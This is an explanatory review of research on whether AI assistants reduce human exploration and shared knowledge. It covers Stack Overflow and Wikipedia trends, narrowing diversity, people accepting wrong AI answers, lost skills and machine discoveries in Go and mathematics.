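Wikipedia has held up much better. In *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024), Reeves, Yin and Simperl compared six language editions from countries where ChatGPT was available with six from countries where it wasn't. Page views grew in both groups, though generally less where ChatGPT was available. They found no effect on the number of edits or editors.

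An average over a whole encyclopedia could hide losses on particular subjects. To look for such losses, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5, the model most ChatGPT users had in 2023, to write its own versions of 2,206 popular and fairly new Wikipedia articles. They classed an article as replaceable if the two versions were more alike than the median pair. They then compared views and edits in the year before ChatGPT's release with those in the year after. Among articles up to six months old, the replaceable ones lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to the others. They also lost about seven edits a month, but this result is only suggestive, and the effect on edits is close to zero for articles older than ten months.

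These losses are relative, since activity on the replaceable articles hardly changed while edits to the other articles went up. Editors may have moved to subjects that ChatGPT couldn't cover, as critics of the knowledge-collapse model would expect. The increase could also come from articles about events after September 2021, when GPT-3.5's training data ended. ChatGPT probably couldn't replace these articles, and new events attract edits anyway.

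Lyu and colleagues point out that editors may also respond more slowly than readers. PPC Land reports that Wikipedia's human traffic has since fallen by 8% in a year. Research summarised in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) suggests that language models make it easier for new editors to start while raising the standard of contributions. Wikipedia's rules forbid editors to publish their own discoveries there, so its edit counts measure how much effort people put into aggregation, the pooling of findings for others to use, and provide very little evidence of how much anyone discovers.

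Evidence on open-source software comes from GitHub, a platform where programmers store code and discuss it in public. Jiang (2026), in *Coding Alone?*, followed about 38,000 freelance developers from 2019 to 2025, measuring how much code each produced per quarter and how much they took part in public exchanges, such as reviewing or commenting on other people's projects. Before mid-2022, a developer whose output was one standard deviation above normal also took part in public exchanges about 0.31 standard deviations more than usual. Afterwards, this figure fell by 44%, to about 0.18.

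Developers' productivity is now less closely linked to how much they talk to other people, though this doesn't mean that either has fallen. The link weakened most for asking questions, troubleshooting and preliminary evaluation, where AI can help directly, and less for contact with new people. Among 237 developers who also answered a survey, the link weakened around the time each said they had started using AI, so the timing is less likely to be a coincidence.

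### Stopped, moved or merely routine

People may be asking fewer questions in public because they have stopped exploring, because they now work through the same problems in private chats with AI, or because AI has taken over routine questions that never produced anything new. Each explanation predicts something different about the questions that remain:

| Explanation | Number of hard questions | Share that is hard or new | Ratings of what remains | Programmers' output |
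|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration stopped | falls | no clear rise | no clear rise | fewer new solutions |
| Work moved to private chats | falls wherever AI helps | rises if AI struggles with hard problems | depends on what moved | holds up or grows |
| Only routine questions went away | stays about the same | rises | rises | holds up |

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on the difficulty of questions. The researchers had a language model grade 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about Python, posted between late 2020 and late 2025. Before ChatGPT, about 33% were basic, 53% intermediate and 15% advanced. Three years later, 7% were basic, 35% intermediate and 54% advanced. The grading is somewhat rough, since the four people who graded 324 questions to provide a standard for the model all agreed on only 124.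 But the code that people posted also became more complex, and an earlier study by Quinn and Gutt, summarised in *Beyond Code*, found the same tendency on an online knowledge-sharing platform.

The remaining questions are also more often about subjects that people rarely discussed before ChatGPT. Questions about OpenAI's programming interface, for example, rose from 0.008% to 0.15% of the total. Basic questions disappeared mainly from subjects where AI systems had plenty of text to learn from. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had seen a similar pattern early on, with larger declines for the most widely used programming languages. A general loss of interest in finding things out would not obviously explain why the declines were larger where AI systems had more training data.

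People may be asking fewer hard questions, even though the shares reported by Han and colleagues make it look as if AI is answering the easy ones and freeing people to concentrate on the hard ones. Hard questions now make up a larger share of a much smaller total. Han and colleagues estimate that by November 2025 the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend. If we apply that drop to the shares for Python, then of every 100 questions that the trend would have produced, only 20 were left. Basic questions fell from 33 to 1, intermediate ones from 53 to 7 and advanced ones from 15 to 11.

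The loss is greater when calculated from the site's raw counts. In late 2025 Stack Overflow received only 3% to 6% as many questions as in November 2022, which would leave two or three of every 15 advanced questions. Both calculations are rough, since they combine shares for one language with totals for many. By either calculation, roughly nine in ten of the missing questions were basic or intermediate. The claim that only routine questions went away is therefore mostly right about what was lost, but it is wrong to exclude advanced questions, which also became rarer.

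Ratings also don't support the claim that the questions that disappeared were bad ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found almost no change in votes during the first six months, but readers should have rated the remaining questions more highly if the bad ones had disappeared. Votes are an imperfect test, because readers may upvote a basic question and largely ignore a difficult one.

Jiang's results fit a move to private chats better than an end to problem-solving, since the developers kept producing code. Stack Overflow's head of community similarly argues, in a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the disappearance of that knowledge. This is a fair point about the millions of answers already on the site, but it doesn't apply to problems that first appear in new software, about which the site now collects very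 little.

### Why it matters where the work went

Kallel and El Louadi say the central empirical challenge is to distinguish knowledge that has been lost from knowledge that has moved elsewhere, and that no measure from a single platform can do this. A programmer's bug gets fixed whether the work happens in public or in private, but the difference matters a great deal to everyone else. In the knowledge-collapse model, a discovery that stays in one person's chat history adds nothing to general knowledge, just as if nobody had made it. KIberblick describes how this can happen within a team. Someone who solved a strange problem used to write the solution down for colleagues. Now five people ask their AI agents the same question and get five slightly different answers.

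Private chats could still add to shared knowledge if AI companies train new systems on them. A fix that one user worked out with a chatbot might then reach others through a later version. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that such data belong to the company that runs the system, so competitors and the public can't inspect or build on them as they could with an answer on Stack Overflow. No one knows how much new knowledge the chats contain. If the AI could already answer the question, the conversation was social learning and contributed nothing new. Only solving a problem that neither the user nor the AI could solve at the start would count as exploration, and none of these studies measures how often that happens.

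The same difficulty affects the public data. Someone who posts a question on Stack Overflow wants to learn from other people, so asking a chatbot instead replaces one kind of social learning with another. The number of answers to new and difficult questions would measure exploration much better than the total number of questions. The nearest available evidence is that experienced users now answer less, but their answers may often have repeated what they already knew. The collapse of Stack Overflow is strong evidence that people share less of their programming knowledge in public, but fairly weak evidence that they explore less.

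### Better work and a narrower collection

People can also keep producing plenty of work while its range shrinks. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), some writers received ideas from a language model for their short stories. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas more creative, but these stories resembled one another more than those that people wrote alone.

The two results are compatible because readers judge one story at a time. Suppose 100 writers each pick one of 100 possible plots at random. Together they will use about 63 different plots. Now suppose half of them take a suggestion from an AI that favours the same ten plots, all better than average. The average story improves, but the collection now contains only about 45 different plots. No writer has a reason to turn the suggestion down, since each gets a better story and the loss of variety shows up only in the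 collection.

Later experiments have mostly had similar results. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 28 studies in *Generative AI and Creativity*. People who worked with AI did better on creative tasks by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the diversity of their ideas fell by more than three quarters of a standard deviation. Most such experiments are short, and the participants have little reason to differ from one another, whereas a novelist who wants to stand out might use the same tool to find out which plots to avoid.

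A separate question is how varied the information from AI systems is. In autumn 2026, journalists including Cawley (2026), in *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity*, reported that chatbots could cause a global "knowledge collapse". Their reports were based on *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which Wright, Augenstein and colleagues had first circulated a year earlier. The researchers use the term in Peterson's sense of a narrowing range of information.

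Wright and colleagues asked 27 language models about 155 topics, some of them specific to one of 12 countries. They broke the answers down into about 70 million separate claims, according to NDTV's *Narrower Range, Uniform Responses*, and measured how much the claims varied. Every model gave less varied information than a simple Google search, and even the best, GPT-5, fell short by at least 18.7%. However, the study also found that newer models generally give more varied answers than older ones.

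The study compares what chatbots and search results offer, which may differ from what people take in. For example, someone who reads only the first search result also sees little variety. The study doesn't measure human contributions either, so it can't show that people have begun to explore less. It does show that people who rely on a chatbot start from a more similar set of facts, which could narrow what they investigate.

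### The range of topics in science

Scientific papers measure exploration more directly than the other measures do, because a paper is supposed to report something new. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. But the research that used AI covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics than the research that didn't.

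Their explanation is that AI works best where data are already plentiful, so it draws scientists towards established questions. As with the stories, each scientist benefits from the choice. But ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, so we can't attribute the whole difference in output to AI. The papers also go back decades, and "AI" here includes older machine-learning methods for analysing data. Copying answers from a chatbot could affect the choice of topics differently.

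If AI helps scientists publish far more work on slightly fewer topics, they may well be discovering more than before, so a narrower range doesn't have to mean less exploration in total. The danger is closer to the one in Zhong and colleagues' model, where populations with less variation lead at first but fall behind later. When a neglected topic, such as an obscure family of viruses, suddenly becomes important, it helps if a few people have already been studying it.

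## Whether people check AI answers and stay able to learn alone

Counts of posts, edits and papers don't measure what people do with an AI's answer. In the models, copying AI can still raise a population's payoff if people practise critical social learning, which requires them to notice wrong answers and be able to find better ones themselves. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly in short experiments on questions with known answers.

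### How often people accept wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants to test whether people notice when an AI's answer is wrong. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." Participants solved seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

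Participants with AI could ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. People with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

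People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with AI rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates how often the AI misled people, because many of them would have given the same tempting wrong answer alone. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, but it includes people who never opened the chat, so it understates the effect on those who did.

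A 30-second time limit in the second experiment made little difference to how often people followed the AI's wrong answers. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. They still accepted most of the AI's wrong answers, but they rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right from wrong answers, not just more suspicious.

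The experiment combined the money with the feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback separately in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI that argued for an answer. With feedback after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21%. Without feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time.

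People mostly learned from this feedback which AI to trust. Jones and colleagues found little sign that true claims were more persuasive than false ones, except when people were already very confident. Trusting a source based on its record resembles the access rule that Collins and colleagues simulated, which did not take individual answers into account and did not raise the population's payoff.

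People may also become less willing to admit that they don't know an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants said "I don't know" less often when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the effect could differ for an AI that is usually right.

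### How close this comes to the thresholds

In the earlier worked example, critical learners who accepted more than about 82% of wrong answers were right less often than people in a population where everyone learns alone. If they accepted more than about 91%, they also earned less. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment accepted 79.8% of wrong answers, just below the first threshold. But the formulas assumed that nobody rejects a right answer, and these participants rejected 7.3% of right answers.

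We can include this second kind of mistake. Let r be the chance of rejecting a right answer, and suppose that anyone who rejects an answer searches alone and uses the result. As before, q is the share of people who are right, v the chance that the environment stays the same, a the chance of accepting a wrong answer and p the chance that a search succeeds:

q = q·v·(1 − r) + [q·v·r + (1 − q·v)·(1 − a)]·p

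The table uses the measured rates for a and r and keeps v = 0.9 and p = 0.5 from the example. If everyone learned alone, they would be right 50% of the time.

| Group in Shaw and Nave's experiments | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | People who would be right in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 79.8% | 7.3% | 45% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 80.0% | 12.4% | 41% |
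| Third experiment, money and feedback | 57.7% | 7.8% | 65% |

With the first experiment's rates, people would be right less often than if they all learned alone, but they would earn more (1.42 compared with 1.30). With money and feedback, critical learning would beat learning alone on both accuracy and earnings.

These figures are only a rough guide, partly because they depend on how often the environment changes. Shaw and Nave also chose puzzles whose wrong answers look right, and people may spot everyday mistakes more easily. Above all, participants had to judge an answer by thinking about it, whereas a critical learner in the model can try it and see what happens. A programmer who runs the AI's code gets this evidence within seconds, but someone who asks an AI about a pension may wait decades for it.

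### Why rarer errors get less checking

As AI makes fewer errors, people have less reason to look for them. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

Suppose checking an answer takes effort worth 10 cents to a worker and always reveals any mistake, and the employer pays a bonus for every correct answer. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the worker's chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $1 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1% it must be at least $10, and at 0.1% at least $100. Below these amounts, a worker who cares only about money will submit whatever the AI produces.

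Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on whether answers turn out to be correct, the pay needed to keep people checking AI answers grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. This is also true if the employer checks a random sample of answers or compares one worker's answers with another's.

According to Bastani and Cachon, an organisation may respond by delaying a better AI, choosing a less reliable one that keeps people alert, or accepting occasional failures. Jason Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which better AI made people careless. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to the account, recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

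Accepting AI errors can be sensible if they are rare and unrelated. In Rogers' model, however, the environment changes, so errors are likely to occur together. An AI might be right about a treatment for years and then be wrong in every case because the disease has changed. By then, its long record of success would have given people good reason to stop checking.

Yin and colleagues propose that employers make the AI give wrong answers on a small share of tasks whose right answers are already known, and pay workers a bonus for catching these planted errors. With planted errors in 5% of tasks and a bonus of $2, checking earns a worker 10 cents per task on average, however accurate the AI normally is. This works only if the planted errors look like real ones and workers respond to the bonus as the theory predicts. The method can keep people alert to familiar kinds of error, but employers can't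 plant errors about changes that nobody has noticed yet.

### What people can do after losing the AI

Someone who notices that an AI answer is wrong still has to find a better one. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how well people work alone after using AI. They recruited 354 people online for a fraction-arithmetic experiment and gave some of them GPT-5, which already had the solutions, for the first 12 problems. They then removed the AI without warning and asked everyone to solve three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and wrong answers did not affect their pay.

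Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 667 new participants, then ran a similar one on reading comprehension with 201. The table gives the results for the final three problems, after exclusions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
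| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is partly misleading because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass this test by asking the AI. In the second experiment, they used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The evidence that people solve fewer problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up more easily.

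The people without AI had also just practised on similar problems and seen the right answer after each mistake, so part of the gap must come from what they learned rather than from anything the AI users lost. Liu and colleagues say that, at the least, AI takes away opportunities to practise. They tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, so we don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with daily use.

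In the repeated experiment, people who had AI for 11 problems solved about 8% fewer of the later problems than people who never had it. This loss is much smaller than the one Collins and colleagues simulated, in which 11 uses would cut a person's success rate by about two thirds. In the example with money and feedback, reducing p by 8% lowers the share of people who are right only from 65% to 62%. Halving p would lower it to 43%.

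### Practice that people miss and skills they lose

Some longer studies suggest that the effect of missed practice lasts. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework later did worse. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of ten years of data from adaptive tutors, programs that adjust exercises to each student. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. With 3.2 million interactions in the data, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but other things also changed for students over those ten years.

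Losing a skill is a different problem from never learning it. An observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), cited by both Liu and colleagues and Shaw and Nave, linked doctors' use of AI during colonoscopies to worse performance without it. The doctors were already trained, so a lack of initial practice can't explain the decline. But because the study was observational, it can't rule out other changes in the hospitals or their patients as the cause.

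The best-known study is much weaker evidence. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Those using ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain areas and remembered less of their own essays. In a final session, 18 participants swapped between ChatGPT and no tool. The former ChatGPT users' brain activity did not fully return to normal.

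*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) objects that the sample was too small for so many comparisons, that the analysis of brain activity had several flaws, and that some results were inconsistent. For example, the original paper reports in one place that the former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately than the other group, and in another that they quoted less accurately. Even without these problems, weaker brain activity would be unsurprising while a machine does much of the writing. Only the last session tests whether any effect persists, and it had about nine people in each group, which is too few to tell us much.

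In their 2026 review, Cash and colleagues argue that basic cognitive abilities are probably more stable than learned skills. They cite research on cognitive training, in which practice improves performance on the trained task but does little for thinking in general. Stopping practice should therefore mainly harm the skill that was practiced. A doctor who no longer reads scans unaided may get worse at reading them without becoming less intelligent.

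People with intact abilities can relearn a lost skill, but exploration may suffer in the meantime. A doctor who has to diagnose a new disease needs to already know how to examine patients. If many doctors lose that skill at once, there will also be fewer people left to teach it.

People can also lack knowledge of the particular thing that has gone wrong. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found that programmers worked faster with a language model but were later slower at tasks such as finding bugs. They generally knew they understood the generated code less well. The experiment had at most 35 participants, but its result fits the everyday experience of having to understand someone else's work before correcting it. In the models' terms, the cost of individual learning rises even if the programmers are as skilled as before.

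### Making people try before they see an answer

An AI tool could ask people for their own attempt before it answers. This produces conditional social learning if they use the AI's answer only when their attempt has failed, which requires them to know whether it has failed. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, all participants answered before they talked to the AI, and without feedback, the AI that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. This shows that people who have made an attempt will often abandon it for a worse answer. Answering first may still have helped, but the experiments had no comparison group that skipped this step.

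Some people try problems on their own without being told to. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or not at all, and they were about as accurate as people without access to it. But the puzzles were short, and fewer people might make the effort on a problem that takes hours.

Delaying the answer is an access rule if the wait is the same for every question. It makes copying less attractive but doesn't help people judge the answer. In Rogers' model, if the wait lowers a copier's payoff by 0.05, the share of people who are right rises from 33% to 39%, while the average payoff stays at 1.30. A delay would do more if people used the time to attempt the problem, since that could turn the delay into conditional learning. None of the experiments above tested a delay by itself. People who dislike waiting could switch to a chatbot that answers at once,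 so a school or employer would probably need to enforce the delay.

### Showing doubt and giving hints

An AI that shows how uncertain it is can help with critical social learning, because people can focus on checking its doubtful answers. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time and flags 80% of its wrong answers, along with 10% of its right ones. About 30% of the flagged answers are then wrong, so checking one is about six times as likely to find an error as checking a random answer. Showing uncertainty also eases Bastani and Cachon's problem, and they recommend AI whose weaknesses people can predict. It again works less well in a changing world, because an AI with outdated information may not flag answers that have become wrong.

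People may not be careful enough with AI answers, even when those answers are doubtful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. People who saw the AI's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

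In another version, people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. They did not show the same pattern of overreliance, but they lost most of the benefit of the AI's help and were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the questions the AI had got right.

There is better evidence for hints. A person who gets a hint still has to solve the problem, so using hints is close to conditional social learning, except that help comes during the attempt instead of as an answer after it. Hints also meet Boyd and Richerson's condition because they make people's own learning easier. In a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, a version that guided students through the problems avoided part of this harm.

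The fractions experiment is consistent with this. In its repeated version, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for hints or clarification later solved 76% of the problems on their own, compared with 77% for people who never had AI and 65% for those who said they had mainly asked for answers. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more interested in learning, even though the groups did about equally well on the initial test.

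When participants were free to decide how to use the AI, only 27% mainly asked for hints, while 61% mainly asked for answers and 12% said they did not use it. They had little to gain from practising fractions for an online study, so students with an exam ahead might choose differently. In the school trial, researchers assigned each student a version, so we can't tell how many would have kept using the guided one if the other had been available.

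## Whether AI's own experiments can replace human exploration

If fewer people can find things out on their own, AI might do it for them. In the models so far, AI mostly passes on what people have discovered, so it has less to pass on when people stop exploring. An AI that runs its own experiments adds new information, so people who copy it no longer depend on a shrinking supply of human discoveries. Whether this works depends on how well the AI can tell a discovery from a mistake.

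### What changes in the models

Suppose an AI searches for the right answer in every generation, finds it with probability z, and then tells anyone who asks, at no cost. In the notation of Rogers' model:

AI copier's payoff = 1 + b·z

The share of copiers doesn't appear in this formula, so the payoff from copying the AI stays the same however many people do it, and Rogers' paradox no longer applies. In the original example, people who learn alone are right 50% of the time and get a payoff of 1.30. They would all switch to the AI if it succeeded more than 30% of the time. An AI that succeeded 90% of the time would give everyone a payoff of 1.90, slightly more than critical learners get by copying one another.

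Use of a mediocre AI would spread too. With z = 40%, people who copy the AI earn 1.40, but only 40% of them are right, which is fewer than if they all learned alone. If they could recognise the AI's wrong answers and then search on their own, 70% would be right and the payoff would be 1.58.

Collins and colleagues found much the same in their simulations. At each step, the AI could either learn individually or adopt the population's average. The researchers varied how many resources its individual learning required and how often it succeeded. When individual learning required few resources and usually succeeded, the population's understanding improved substantially, whether or not people judged the AI's answers. When it required few resources but often failed, the AI kept learning individually and reaching wrong conclusions, and the population's understanding suffered unless people judged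 its answers.

In the knowledge-collapse model, Acemoglu and colleagues represent AI's own discoveries as "synthetic data," which adds to general knowledge without any human effort. If g is the amount it adds in each generation, the equation for the stock of general knowledge becomes:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ·I·e + g) + Σ²

The table applies this to the medical example in which knowledge collapses from any starting point. It measures AI's discoveries against what doctors added in each generation before they had AI.

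| AI's discoveries, compared with doctors' former findings | Right about the general part in the long run | Doctors' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.59 |
| 25% | 73% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.73 |
| 100% | 85% | 0.78 |
| Before AI | 84% | 0.66 |

If AI discovers about a quarter as much as doctors used to, doctors are as well off as before, although they know less about medicine. To keep general knowledge at its old level, AI would have to supply about 92% of what doctors used to add. Any amount of AI discovery prevents general knowledge from collapsing completely, but more accurate AI advice still lowers it. The main result of Acemoglu and colleagues therefore holds as long as AI can't fully replace human findings.

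Synthetic data will probably work best where a machine can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. Where checking is slow or expensive, an AI that learns from its own output may just repeat its errors.

### What Go players learned from machines

Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory, is about as favourable a case for AI's own experiments as there is, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from human games, but later programs have learned without any, as Beheim (2025) notes in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*.

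These programs' discoveries seem to have improved human play. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950. The quality of their moves had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to depart from previously recorded games at an earlier move. New moves had scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, but this gap shrank to about 0.09 points after the victory.

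Memorising the programs' moves could explain some of this improvement, but Shin and colleagues found that quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from their program's first choice. It also rose after the first 20 moves, by which point nearly every game has reached a position not seen in any earlier game in the data. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) also finds that professionals now sustain positions in which distant parts of the board affect one another more strongly, as the programs do. Copying therefore appears to have made players better at working things out for themselves, which is Boyd and Richerson's condition for copying to benefit a population.

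The range of openings narrowed, however. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied standard patterns, which they defined as the first eight moves in a corner of the board. The most popular pattern of the AI era was almost unknown before 2017, but its share soon reached 18.7%. The combined share of each year's four most common patterns rose from 8–13% to as much as 37%. A broader measure of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20. Choi and colleagues found the greatest concentration among the strongest players, who may have been best able to learn from moves that the programs didn't explain.

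Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on the later stages of the game, which they can't prepare in the same way. This is a small example of the shift in effort that critics of the knowledge-collapse model expect.

AI may not be the only reason for the narrowing. Beheim analysed 118,348 games played since 1600 and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disturbance in openings. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a review of research on human and AI creativity, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) point out that the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and that players had begun to merge into a few large groups before superhuman AI. Beheim used the first two moves of each game, while Choi and colleagues looked at longer patterns, so AI may have changed how players continue an opening more than how they begin it. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024)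 found a similar association in chess, where groups of players who had received more AI feedback used a less diverse set of openings.

### Whether people keep what machines discover

Go players study for years and can replay the programs' games as often as they like, but people with less time may lose a machine's discovery soon after they see it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 177 people who played a route-planning game in chains of eight. Each player watched the previous player's route through a network of six points, then had 15 seconds to choose their own route through it. The best route often began with a large loss, which people tend to avoid.

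In some chains, the researchers replaced the second player with an algorithm that didn't avoid early losses. On networks where avoiding them was a mistake, this raised the next person's score by about 31 points. The person after that gained perhaps 13 points, which could be due to chance, and later players gained nothing. People copied the algorithm's moves less often than equally successful human moves, although nobody told them which player was an algorithm. They apparently distrusted routes that began with losses, regardless of who had chosen them.

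A later experiment had a better outcome. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,155 people to play a similar game in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines trained on 1,000 networks. The machines had learned to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. Only one of the 600 players in the all-human populations discovered this strategy. In nine of the 15 populations with machines, people still used it four generations later, and many could explain it in writing.

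These participants could see the average scores of five earlier players and choose one to learn from. In the first generation after the machines, 90% of them chose a machine. They also watched and repeated its moves on several networks, so they could learn a general strategy instead of a single route. In Brinkmann and colleagues' computer simulation, the machines' advantage disappeared when people copied a random member of the previous generation, as Rogers' copiers do. The researchers conclude that a machine's discovery lasts if people would rarely find it alone, can learn it, and can see that it works better.

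Some useful discoveries don't meet the second of these conditions. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, solves problems that people can't. But Brinkmann and colleagues note that its discoveries haven't become part of human intuition as AlphaGo's have. Biologists can use a predicted shape without being able to predict the next one themselves. AI can replace human exploration in such a case, but people then depend on continued access to the AI.

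### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check AI's discoveries unusually reliably with Lean, a programming language for proofs. A computer can verify each step of a proof in Lean, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. The research organisation Epoch AI used Lean to test AI systems on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of these problems, chose ones that seemed difficult and important enough for a solution to merit publication in a leading journal.

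According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five AI systems had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other systems solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but the cost of exploring includes the failures, for AI as well as for people. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

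By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. OpenAI had released more than 700 proofs that month, which settled many of the 68 at once. All of the problems had been open in August, so a correct solution is new knowledge rather than a copy of an earlier proof. Novelty can be hard to establish. According to Quanta Magazine, some problems that Bloom's list reclassified as solved in 2024 and 2025 had been solved years earlier.

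OpenAI's release includes both Lean proofs and ordinary papers, and the difference affects how far others can rely on the results. Checking an ordinary proof takes mathematicians a lot of work, and translating it into Lean can take much more work than writing it. An OpenAI system had earlier solved one problem with an 18-page written proof, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a result that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

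After a Lean proof is verified, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out when OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August 2026. None of the ten had been peer reviewed at that point. People also chose the questions, since Erdős posed or studied the problems and Bloom selected them. There is therefore good evidence that AI can now search for answers to some hard mathematical questions, but much less evidence about whether it would find questions worth asking.

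### When the test is outside the computer

Someone or something has to make and test a new compound to learn whether it works, because checking the reasoning behind it isn't enough. A computer model can help by suggesting promising candidates. Suppose one compound in 1,000 works, and a model correctly classifies 95% of the compounds that work and 95% of those that don't. It will pass about 51 of every 1,000 compounds, and on average only about one of these will work. The laboratory then has far fewer compounds to test, but it still has to test them to find out which, if any, work.

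Machines may take over much of the testing as well. Brinkmann and colleagues give chemical recipes as an example of what automated equipment can explore quickly and on a large scale. If the equipment measures the right property, people who copy the results are in a similar position to Go players. A test that takes years, such as whether a drug prevents dementia, is much harder to automate, because faster reasoning doesn't make patients age faster. An AI may then produce many more hypotheses than anyone can test, and people may start to rely on its predictions as if they were results.

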